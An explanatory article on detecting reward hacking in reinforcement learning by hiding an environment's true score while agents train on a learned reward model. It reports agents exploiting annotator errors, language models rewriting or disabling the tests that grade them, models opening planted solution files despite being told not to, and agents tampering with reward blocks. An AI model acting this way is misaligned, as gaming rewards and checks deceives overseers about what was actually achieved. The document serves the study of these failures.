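# Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents exploit flaws in a learned reward model, using environments whose true score is known

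## What the test is and what it can show

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward. A program, the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated workshop, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high rewards become more frequent. In many systems the rewards come from a second trained model, called a reward model, which estimates how highly a person would rate the agent's behaviour. These estimates contain errors, and an agent that trains against them for long enough can learn to collect reward from the errors instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

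To test whether an agent exploits flaws in a learned reward model, an experimenter takes an environment that already computes an exact score, hides that score from the agent, and trains the agent on the model's rewards. The experimenter logs both the learned reward and the hidden score. If the learned reward rises while the hidden score falls, the agent may be exploiting the model's errors, and the experimenter can look at what it is doing.

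### Learning from a reward, and learning the reward itself

A reinforcement-learning agent usually acts in steps. At each step it gets an observation, such as the pixels on a screen, and takes an action. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of what the agent observed and did during it. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each available action in every situation. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because policies and environments both involve chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return, written $J(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high $J$.

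All of this assumes that someone can write the reward down. That is easy for a game with a points counter. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is not. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits the task tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what people wanted. Demonstrations help with some tasks, but a person cannot easily demonstrate how to move a body that has many joints and is not shaped like a human's. People can usually still recognise good behaviour when they see it.

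It is impractical for a person to score every step, since training can take thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead had people compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long, fitted a neural network to the comparisons, and used the network's output as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. By 2023 this approach had become the central method for fine-tuning large language models (Casper, Davies and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

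The *annotator*, also called the reward model, is the learned model that assigns the rewards. The *labeller* is the person or program whose judgements the annotator learned from. Papers use these words differently. For example, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) uses "annotator" for the labeller.

### Two returns for every policy

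Call the environment's own reward $r^*$, the true reward, and the annotator's reward $\hat r$, the proxy reward. Every policy then has two expected returns:

$$J^*(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^*_t\Big],\qquad \hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat r_t\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory that the policy produces. The two formulas use the same trajectories and discount but different rewards. The agent trains on $\hat J$, and the experimenter scores it on $J^*$ without letting that score influence training. A *proxy-labelled environment* is one whose own reward has been replaced by the annotator's.

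Outside such experiments, developers rarely know the true score $J^*$. Casper and colleagues point out that people mostly learn a reward because they do not know the true one, so they cannot evaluate the learned reward directly. Instead, developers train a policy against it and ask people to judge the result. But human approval was also the training signal, so training and evaluation tend to fail in the same places. A score that the environment computes by itself does not depend on human approval, so it can reveal these shared failures.

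The environment's score is "true" only because the experimenters define it that way. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the human labeller penalised the character's death, which the game score does not. Part of the mismatch between the labeller's judgements and the score therefore came from different definitions of the task.

An invented example shows how the two returns can differ. A simulated robot has to carry ten crates past a sensor and put them on a shelf, and the environment gives one point per shelved crate. The annotator sees only the sensor's readings and has learned that crates passing the sensor are a good sign. Behaviour A shelves all ten crates, behaviour B shelves five and stops, and behaviour C carries one crate in circles past the sensor.

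| Policy | True return $J^*$ | Proxy return $\hat J$ |
|---|---|---|
| A: does the task | 10 | 9 |
| B: does half the task | 5 | 5 |
| C: loops before the sensor | 0 | 14 |
| 60% B, 40% A | 7 | 6.6 |
| 20% A, 80% C | 2 | 13 |

The last two rows are policies that choose a behaviour at random for each whole episode, so their expected returns are weighted averages. The first mixture has a return of $0.6\times5+0.4\times10=7$ on the true reward and $0.6\times5+0.4\times9=6.6$ on the proxy. The second has a return of $0.2\times10+0.8\times0=2$ on the true reward and $0.2\times9+0.8\times14=13$ on the proxy.

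Suppose the robot starts near B. As it improves, it passes through mixtures of B and A, and both returns rise together, so neither curve shows that they will later diverge. Then the robot discovers looping and moves from A to C. The proxy return rises from 9 to 14 while the true return falls from 10 to 0, a loss of two true points for each proxy point gained. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) draw a curve of the same shape, in which the true return rises and then collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. As a real case, they point to the Atari runs of Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents trained against a frozen annotator (one that no longer updates).

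The annotator's mistake about looping is an example of a *quirk*, which in later sections means an error that the agent is able to earn reward from. The same mistake would be harmless if the robot could not turn round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from language models, where a reward model associates length with quality and the language model learns to produce long explanations. *Exploitation* means raising the proxy reward through quirks at the expense of the true reward. The term does not imply intention, because the learning algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward.

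### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Take a set of policies $\Pi$. The proxy is *hackable* on $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$\hat J(\pi)<\hat J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi)>J^*(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Otherwise, it is unhackable on that set. The crate robot's proxy is unhackable on the set {A, B}, and remains so when the set also includes all mixtures of A and B. Adding C makes it hackable.

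A proxy reward can omit part of the true reward and still be unhackable, meaning that it never ranks a worse choice strictly above a better one. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each room is truly worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable over the eight possible combinations, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

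That good news depends on the set being small. Skalse and colleagues prove, for environments with finitely many states and actions, that over the set of all policies an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return or rank every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does. The crate robot shows why this is so demanding. Suppose a better annotator gives C its proper return of 0, so that the proxy returns are 9, 5 and 0 against true returns of 10, 5 and 0. The ranking of the three behaviours is now perfect. But a policy that plays A in 52% of episodes and C in the rest has a true return of 5.2 and a proxy return of 4.68. Switching from it to B raises the proxy return by 0.32 and lowers the true return by 0.2. By the definition, this proxy is hackable too. (Policies that redraw their action at every step do not mix so neatly, and need a separate proof, but the result is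 the same.)

So practically every learned reward is hackable in this sense, and calling one hackable does not by itself reveal much about any particular annotator. Nobody would worry about 0.2 of a crate. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring disagreements below some threshold.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), a later paper, uses a different threshold. It starts from a base policy and requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions this policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the base policy is the mixture of 60% B and 40% A, with a true return of 7, and the annotator is the original one. Looping maximises the proxy and earns 0, so it is a hack under both definitions. The definitions disagree about a policy of 80% A and 20% C, which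 has a true return of 8 and a proxy return of 10. This policy gives up real crates for loops compared with plain A, but it still improves on the base policy. An experimenter who reports a fall in true return should therefore say whether it is measured from the best point of the run or from its start.

### Why the agent may never find the hack

Hackability is, in Skalse and colleagues' words, "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists. Whether an agent hacks the proxy also depends heavily on the route its learning algorithm takes through the space of policies. To learn to loop, the crate robot must first happen to turn back while carrying a crate, and do so often enough for the extra reward to affect its learning. If early training makes it a reliable shelver, that may never happen. It would then settle on A, with a proxy return of 9,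 and miss the 14 points available from looping.

Some of the pairs of behaviours that make a proxy hackable are also of no use to an optimiser. The definition is symmetric, so it counts behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Training on the proxy is very unlikely to produce such behaviour, which would be harmless anyway.

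An agent can look well behaved because it is too weak to find a flaw. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) says that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, while a poorer one misses it and stays closer to what the designer wanted. Even a deliberately planted flaw can go unused. In two of the eight settings in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the model never exploited the planted bias.

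The test is therefore better at finding errors than at showing there are none. If the proxy return climbs while the true return collapses, and other explanations have been ruled out, the annotator has an error that this agent can exploit. A clean run shows only that this agent did not exploit such an error during its training. It is weak evidence about a larger agent, or about the same agent trained for ten times as many steps.

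### Other routes to a bad score

The term "reward hacking" covers several kinds of failure. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists exploiting learned rewards, exploiting visible test cases, manipulating the environment a program runs in, and neglecting whatever isn't measured. The test described here is meant to detect only the exploitation of learned rewards, but three other failures can resemble it.

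A badly hand-written reward is a different problem from a flawed learned reward model. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over. In a boat-racing game, the designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same ones. In both cases the mistake is in a formula that anyone can read and correct, whereas a learned reward model's mistakes are in network weights that nobody wrote by hand. Those mistakes can come from wrong labels, as when a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object and human evaluators thought it was grasping the object. They can also come from poor generalisation, even when every label is correct. A badly written reward affects the experiment when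 it is the environment's own score. If that score rewards circling, $J^*$ rises when the boat circles, and the experimenter is comparing the learned reward with a wrong measure of performance.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and exclude merely gaming a reward function. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for example, a coding model with write access to the tests that grade its code learns to replace the checks with print statements that always pass. In a well-built proxy-labelled environment, the annotator runs outside the environment, and the agent cannot directly alter the annotator's weights or output.

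Skalse and colleagues regard the distinction between tampering and gaming as somewhat imprecise, and it is hard to draw when sensors are involved. The crate robot's sensor readings are accurate, but the annotator draws the wrong conclusion from them, which makes this a case of exploitation. If the robot taped over the sensor, it would be tampering with the reward function's input, in Everitt and colleagues' terms. The hovering hand is somewhere near the border between the two.

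A low true score can also mean that the agent failed to learn. Deep reinforcement learning is unstable and sensitive to its starting conditions, as Casper and colleagues stress, and many runs go badly. In their Atari work, Ibarz and colleagues distinguished two causes of a poor game score: a reward model that does not fit its data, and an agent that fails to maximise the reward it gets. The proxy return helps to separate a failed learner from an exploiter. A crate robot that drives into a wall all day has a true return of 0, just like one that loops, but its proxy return is low while the looping robot's is high. The experimenter therefore logs both returns.

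### Where the test came from

Hiding the reward began as a way to check that a method worked. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn from comparisons, so they withheld the known rewards of existing tasks and measured the result against ordinary training. They mentioned in passing that fresh feedback during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

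Later in 2017, Leike, Martic and colleagues studied the gap between two scores in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their environments are grids of at most ten cells by ten, each with a visible reward and a performance function hidden from the agent. They acknowledged that judging an agent on something it cannot observe may seem unfair, but replied that real applications are likely to do the same. They wrote the rewards by hand, without annotators. The design is still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports results for language-model agents on the same kind of grids. In the absent-supervisor grid, the agents averaged 25.8 on the observed reward and 12.3 on the hidden one.

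In their 2018 Atari work, Ibarz and colleagues combined the elements of the test. They trained agents on a learned reward, hid the game score, and deliberately looked for exploitation. In the same month, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* called the question of whether such exploitation can be overcome in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) recommends that researchers make learned reward functions robust to networks that search for their errors, and "regularly test them for exploitable loopholes". The paper draws on work on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a neural network err. It argues that a network tasked with maximising a learned reward has an incentive to find that reward's errors, much as an attacker would.

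Five years later, Wang and colleagues still list obstacles to running this test in ordinary language-model training. The true quality of an answer usually can't be observed, the judge's biases are hard to separate, and nobody knows at which step the hacking began. They therefore built a setting in which they controlled the bias.

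## Choosing an environment and hiding its true score

A suitable environment has a true score that the experimenter can compute for every trajectory. It also allows behaviour that the annotator's training data did not cover, and its task is one the agent can learn when trained on the true reward. Many popular environments lack at least one of these properties, and most need changes before their score is really hidden.

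### What the environment must offer

Few environments have both an exact score and room for exploitation. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that ordinary mathematics training has only the exact score. A program can easily compare the model's answer with the right one, but passing that check is nearly the same as solving the problem. Large coding environments do have loopholes, but checking whether the model really did the job takes a lot of work and judgement. A learned annotator eases this problem because it makes errors of its own, so the environment only has to allow behaviours that trigger them.

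If the agent can reach only a few situations, labelled examples may cover nearly all of them, leaving few errors in the reward model to find. The agent can reach more situations in the Atari game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The human demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues used never show tunnelling behind the wall, but some of their agents discovered it, and the score depended heavily on whether they did. An annotator trained only on those demonstrations would have to rate tunnelling without having seen it.

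A control run on the true reward shows whether the agent can learn the task at all. In *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), agents played NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. Those trained only on a reward for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level had a success rate of zero. If an agent trained on a proxy also scores zero on such a task, the result can't be used to judge the annotator.

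An agent trained on a learned reward can, however, outscore the control agent trained on the true score. In Ibarz and colleagues' comparison, agents trained on a learned reward reached 19 in Pong and 52,000 in Private Eye, against 11 and 42,500 for agents trained on the game score. The agents trained on the game score did better in Breakout, by 310 to 85, and in Hero, by 106,000 to 35,000.

### Games, robots, grids and language tasks

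| Environment | Cost | Realism | Exactness of the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Moderate | Rich images and long episodes, artificial goals | Exact, but points may not reflect good play |
| Simulated robots | Low | Continuous movement, simple goals | Exact, but may include terms no viewer can see |
| Gridworlds | Very low for small agents | Low | Exact, and written for the experiment |
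| Language tasks with an exact checker | High | Closest to the systems now in use | Exact for whatever the checker covers |

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing, for a day on a single graphics card. Labelling 5,000 pairs of clips took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. On their simulated robots, 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, while Atari agents given 5,500 often still fell short of it. Robots therefore need fewer comparisons, but their rewards are also simple formulas (second-degree polynomials of the robot's measurements), which may give an annotator few chances to make mistakes. The standard formulas also penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed that term because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

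Gridworlds are small enough for an experimenter to follow every move, but experiments on them become expensive when the agent is a language model. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, budget limits constrained the runs of a 14-billion-parameter model on two of the four grids used for training.

Language tasks with an exact checker are the closest to the tasks developers train models on. The checker can grade each output, as in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which uses a task about access-control rules. Most language tasks have no such checker, so researchers use a gold reward model, a second learned model whose score stands in for the true score.

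### How the score leaks

Atari games show the score on the screen, and in the Atari studies the reward model receives the same images as the agent. It could learn to read the score instead of judging the play. Its rewards would then be unusually accurate, and the experimenter might conclude that learned rewards are hard to exploit. To prevent this, Ibarz and colleagues covered the score with a constant black background. Christiano and colleagues had done the same, and had also blanked the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, since both closely track the reward.

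Inconsistent masking can hurt the agent's performance. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally blanked slightly different parts of the screen in the human demonstrations and in the agent's own play. In the games that relied most on demonstrations, the agent's score fell to zero, even though nothing was wrong with the annotator.

The end of an episode can also leak information about the task, though less obviously, because many environments stop when the agent succeeds or fails. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, gives two standard examples. In CartPole the episode ends when a balanced pole falls, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. Only the sign of the reward has to be learned, since a constant positive reward is enough to teach an agent to keep the pole up and a constant negative one is enough to teach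 it to reach the hilltop quickly.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, isolates the effect. The agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A learning algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes early does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one, regardless of what it has learned about the task.

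Early endings are especially troublesome when the reward model is trained on comparisons between clips of equal length. Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes none of those comparisons, so the labels cannot determine that constant. If all episodes have the same length, the constant shifts every policy's total equally, but if episodes can end early, it can change which policy scores higher. Suppose a robot that walks for 200 steps earns 0.5 per step, a total of 100, while one that falls at step 20 has earned 0.2 per step, a total of 4. Subtracting 0.6 from every step changes the totals to −20 and −8, so falling over now scores higher than walking. If the agent then learned to fall, its true score would collapse and this would look like exploitation, though a fixed episode length would have prevented it.

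In their Atari study, Ibarz and colleagues withheld the signals for losing a life and for the end of an episode, so that the agent experienced one continuous game. Where a program labelled the clips, they replaced each episode end with a penalty in every game except Pong, and the agent had to learn this penalty like any other part of the task. Christiano and colleagues likewise replaced the rule that stops a simulated robot when it falls with a penalty for falling. Ready-made versions now exist. *imitation* (2022), the paper that describes the library, lists variants of the Hopper, Ant and Walker robots that no longer stop early. (Half Cheetah and Swimmer never did.)

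Removing episode boundaries to close this leak can change the task. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. Without the boundaries, Ibarz and colleagues' agents never learned to surface, because the extra shooting time outweighed the small penalty when the game ended. They scored about 500, against 12,400 for the agent trained on the true reward. An experimenter who masked only the proxy run could mistake such a gap for exploitation, so the control run needs the same masks.

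A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of well-known environments, which may reveal the true score before the experiment begins. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* therefore gives its models only the grid, the symbol that represents them and the available actions. But a model may then score badly because it wasn't told the goal. When the experimenters told one model to complete laps of a racing grid, its average hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. A stronger model without any instructions averaged 48.42. So the missing goal explained part of the first model's poor result, but a capable model could work out the task from the grid.

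Some information about the true score reaches the agent by design when a program labels clips according to the game score. In Ibarz and colleagues' runs, these labels covered at most 340,000 of 50 million agent steps, or 0.7%.

### Whether the true score is the right one

A true score can be flawed even when it is well hidden. The best-known example comes from Klissarov and colleagues' NetHack agents. Their reward model learned from a language model's comparisons of the short text messages that the game displays. In one task, an agent trained on both this learned reward and the environment's reward had to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. About 30% of its attempts counted as successes, though nobody had made meaningful progress on the task before without human demonstrations.

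The agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations, then killed it and ate the corpse. While hallucinating, it approached another monster and avoided attacking it. Hallucination changes how monsters appear, and eventually this one looked like the oracle. The environment registers success when a nearby character *appears* to be the oracle, so the task ended with full reward.

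The environment's reward was part of the training signal, so the score was not hidden in this run. But hiding it would not have fixed the check, because both rewards can rise together when an agent does this, leaving no gap between the curves to investigate. Klissarov and colleagues found the trick by looking at what the agent did. They then changed the check to count success only when the agent is not hallucinating, and their method still solved the task, though less often.

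The original behaviour is hard to attribute to a single cause. The environment's check was flawed, but agents trained on the environment's reward alone never found the flaw. The annotator's reward gave the agent the skills to find it. When the experimenters slightly reworded the instructions to the language model that labelled the messages, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle.

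NetHack's ordinary score also has a flaw, because it rewards players for killing the pet they start with. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games. Agents trained only on the annotator's reward did so in 33.4%, with wide variation between runs, and still achieved a higher score. If the score is defined as the true reward, sparing the pet counts as a mistake, but most players would disagree.

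Human labellers can disagree with a score too. In Pong and Breakout, the people labelling clips for Ibarz and colleagues cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart was sometimes worthwhile. For an experimenter who wants to study the annotator's errors, the simplest way to guarantee that the labeller and the score agree is to have a program label the clips from the true score, as in most of those runs.

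A score can also be high by accident. In a gridworld that measures whether an agent leaves a shutdown mechanism alone, a Qwen3 model earned a nearly perfect hidden score of 41.27. Its reasoning showed that it had walked into the shutdown tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect. Some high-scoring trajectories are therefore worth reading, as well as low-scoring ones.

### Loopholes that a program can check

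In two environments from 2026, researchers can check each act of exploitation exactly. In Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown-Code, a language model must combine a given list of numbers into an expression that equals a given target. The model can write to both the file that states the problem, with a blank for the expression, and the file that contains the test.

The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the problem as originally set, and the experimenters keep it out of training. A trajectory counts as a hack when

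$$R_{\text{proxy}}=1\quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{true}}=0.$$

This labels every attempt, whereas two average returns can only show that something went wrong somewhere. The model can get such a result only by rewriting the test or changing the problem.

Only two of eight models trained directly on the proxy learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of those were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then reached hack rates of 80–90% during reinforcement learning, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. The examples also affected how the models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, whereas a smaller model that had found a hack on its own changed the target to a number it could reach. Whether an agent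 hacks therefore depends on its starting policy as well as the environment, because a model that has already seen the loophole doesn't have to find it by chance.

The design also lets researchers train a control model directly on the true reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) does this in Countdown-Code, using a set of demonstrations in which 10% are hacks. Training on the proxy alone quickly produced hacking. Adding a reward learned from the demonstrations brought accuracy close to the control model's, with very little hacking.

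*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds loopholes to existing environments. It wraps text games in a simulated file system and plants loopholes such as source code with a bug or a file containing the solution. In two-player games, a planted file may reveal the opponent's instructions or let the agent alter what the opponent reads. Every action passes through the wrapper, which flags any use of a planted loophole. Across twelve models, the average hack rate was 17.2%, ranging by loophole from 3.8% for tampering with the opponent's input to 34.8% for the planted bug. Models generally hacked more on harder versions of a game.

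The same approach works on more realistic tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder with the reference solution and hidden tests to 89 terminal and coding tasks, and collected 2,225 runs for about $2,500. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks without a warning, and in none when told not to access solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 16.3% of tasks even when explicitly told not to read the folder. These rates are a lower bound on hacking, because the monitors miss any loophole that nobody planted. A flag also shows only that the model opened a file, so it doesn't distinguish concealed use from cases like one run in which Claude Opus 5 read the tests and then disclosed this in its final report.

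Neither environment contains a learned reward model. In Countdown-Code, the loophole is a programmed check that the model can edit, so exploiting it is reward tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. In the hack-verifiable environments, the loophole is in the agent's surroundings, and the experiments test finished models without training them further. Khalifa and colleagues explicitly say that their environment does not cover reward models that judge natural language. High hack rates here show that models will use a shortcut within reach, but not that the same models would find a learned reward model's errors.

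### Feedback within the agent's reach

In a proxy-labelled environment, the agent cannot tamper with the annotator. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes this protection on purpose. Its agents collect apples in a three-dimensional world and receive their reward only through pairs of blocks in that world. The distance between two blocks along one axis encodes the current reward, so an agent that pushes a block changes the reward it receives. The experimenters evaluate the agent on the true return, which it never observes.

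Three kinds of agent behaved differently. One that learned from immediate rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off. One that imitated demonstrations sent through the blocks collected apples and left the blocks alone. The third, which chose each action using an adviser's estimate of that action's value, gathered apples as intended until its path happened to bring it next to a block, and then picked the block up.

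Moving the blocks is tampering, because the feedback is correct until the agent corrupts it. Kumar and colleagues measure corruption as the difference between the value written to the blocks and the value later read from them. In a proxy-labelled environment, the experimenter can make the same comparison by logging each reward when the annotator computes it and again when the agent receives it. Any difference, apart from deliberate rescaling, means that something other than the annotator's judgement is affecting the reward.

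## Training an annotator whose errors arise naturally

Because the true score is hidden from the agent, its rewards must come from another source. The most direct option is to train an annotator the way developers train real reward models, without adding errors on purpose. The resulting errors are realistic, but experimenters don't know in advance where they will occur, so some add a known bias instead. The kinds of errors depend on the behaviour the labeller sees, the number of comparisons, the annotator's size and inputs, and who does the labelling.

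### From clips to rewards

Ibarz and colleagues follow the usual procedure in their Atari experiments. An agent plays the game, at first with a policy that imitates human demonstrations. A program cuts random clips from the recording, each 25 agent steps long, or about 1.7 seconds of play. The labeller looks at two clips and picks the better one, declares a tie, or says the two can't be compared, in which case the experimenters discard the pair.

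After 500 such comparisons, they fit the annotator, a small neural network that takes four consecutive frames and outputs one number, the reward. The agent trains on those rewards for 100,000 steps, new clips of its play go to the labeller, and the annotator trains further on all the labels so far. Each run repeats this cycle 500 times. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, requested less often as training went on, and the reduced schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133.

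The labeller never gives a number, so training needs a rule that turns rewards into predicted choices. Christiano and colleagues and the later Atari study both use the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_{o\in\sigma^1}\hat r(o)}{\exp\sum_{o\in\sigma^1}\hat r(o)+\exp\sum_{o\in\sigma^2}\hat r(o)}$$

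where $\hat r(o)$ is the annotator's reward for the observation $o$. With $\hat P$ as shorthand for this probability, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big(\mu\ln\hat P+(1-\mu)\ln(1-\hat P)\big)$$

The label $\mu$ is 1 if the labeller chose the first clip, 0 if the second, and ½ for a tie.

Suppose the annotator's rewards add up to 2 over the first clip and 1 over the second. The predicted probability that the labeller chooses the first clip is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)=7.39/(7.39+2.72)=0.73$. If the labeller chose the first clip, the pair adds $-\ln 0.73=0.31$ to the loss. If the labeller chose the second, it adds $-\ln 0.27=1.31$, and the next training step lowers the first clip's rewards and raises the second's.

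A single mistake by the labeller can add a lot to this loss. If the totals differed by 10 and the labeller picked the worse clip, that pair would add about 10. Both studies therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. The Atari study does this by replacing $\hat P$ with $0.9\hat P+0.05$, which limits the loss from any one choice to at most $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.

Some errors follow from the format of the data. Comparing clips with rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing clips with rewards of 10 and 100, so the annotator learns the size of rewards only indirectly, through comparisons with clips whose rewards fall in between. In games with rare rewards, many pairs are ties because neither clip earned a reward. The loss depends only on each clip's total, so the annotator can match the labels without learning which of the 25 steps earned the reward. Ibarz and colleagues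 found that their annotators generally matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and that agents could exploit the difference in games where they can collect badly timed rewards.

A poor fit to the labels can be harmless, though. In the racing game Enduro, the annotator's loss stayed at more than four times its theoretical minimum. Points accumulate continuously with speed, so nearly identical clips differ by a point, and the annotator never learned to tell them apart. But it learned that crashes reduce the score, and the agent played well.

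### An accurate annotator and a bad agent

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies the reverse case, where the reward model fits well but the agent performs badly, using three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

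They trained an expert on the true reward, then mixed random actions into its behaviour at rates from 0 to 100%, which gave trajectories ranging in quality from expert to random. For the largest dataset, they took 324 whole trajectories and had a program compare every pair by true return, making 52,326 comparisons. They tested the annotator on 1,770 comparisons among 60 trajectories that it had not trained on. They then trained new agents on the annotator's rewards for a million steps, and control agents on the true reward, with three runs of each.

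| Task | Annotator's accuracy on unseen pairs | Proxy return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

In each pair of figures, the agent trained on the annotator comes first and the control agent second.

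In all three tasks, the agent trained on the annotator had a higher proxy return (the annotator's score) than the control agent, so it had succeeded at what it was trained to do and the reward was at fault. In Half Cheetah, a running robot task, the agent trained with the largest dataset instead failed to maximise its reward. Its true return was only 1,237 against the control's 3,447, and its proxy return was also lower, at 191 against 816.

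In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. The annotator had correctly scored trajectories with a folded arm below successful ones in the test data. But in the training data, high-speed states had slightly higher rewards on average, and the arm never spun nearly as fast as the agent spun it, so the small error grew very large.

In Feeding, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The annotator learned to reward the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance between them. The two measures agree only while the spoon is in front of the mouth, and the agent learned to move it past the mouth, towards the back of the patient's head.

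Testing on unseen pairs showed high accuracy but could not reveal either error, because those pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training data. The agent then reached states that the mixture rarely or never produced.

### Data, size, inputs and noise

More labels of the same kind may not help. In Feeding, raising the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326 took the success rate from 5.7% to 43.7% and 60.3%, but in Itch Scratching the success rate never rose above 1.3%. In Reacher, the true return was −13.3, −11.9 and −42.7 as the dataset grew, so the largest dataset gave the worst agent by this measure, although the annotator's test accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 96.6%. The data lacked examples from the states where the wrong rule and the right one disagree. Tien and colleagues suggest asking the labeller about new behaviour as the agent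 produces it.

A larger annotator can make the problem worse. Tien and colleagues compared annotators with the true reward using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations without training an agent. Equivalent functions have a distance of 0. A larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the labelled data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the situations that agents reached in training (0.707 against 0.598).

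The annotator's inputs can include too much or too little information. Reacher's true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the size of the action, but the annotator also received joint angles and speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed these extra inputs, the agent's performance improved drastically. Removing inputs did not help in Feeding, because the true reward uses the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

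A separate set of Feeding runs tested the effect of missing information by hiding the state of the food from the annotator. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A control agent that lacked the same information succeeded 99.0% of the time. So a robot can feed a patient without tracking the food, but the annotator needs that information to learn what counts as feeding.

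Itch Scratching remained unsolved even when the annotator received every relevant input and no distractors. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since its last contact and does not press too hard. The annotator never learned this combination of conditions. Adding a single input indicating whether a scratch had just happened led to much better agents.

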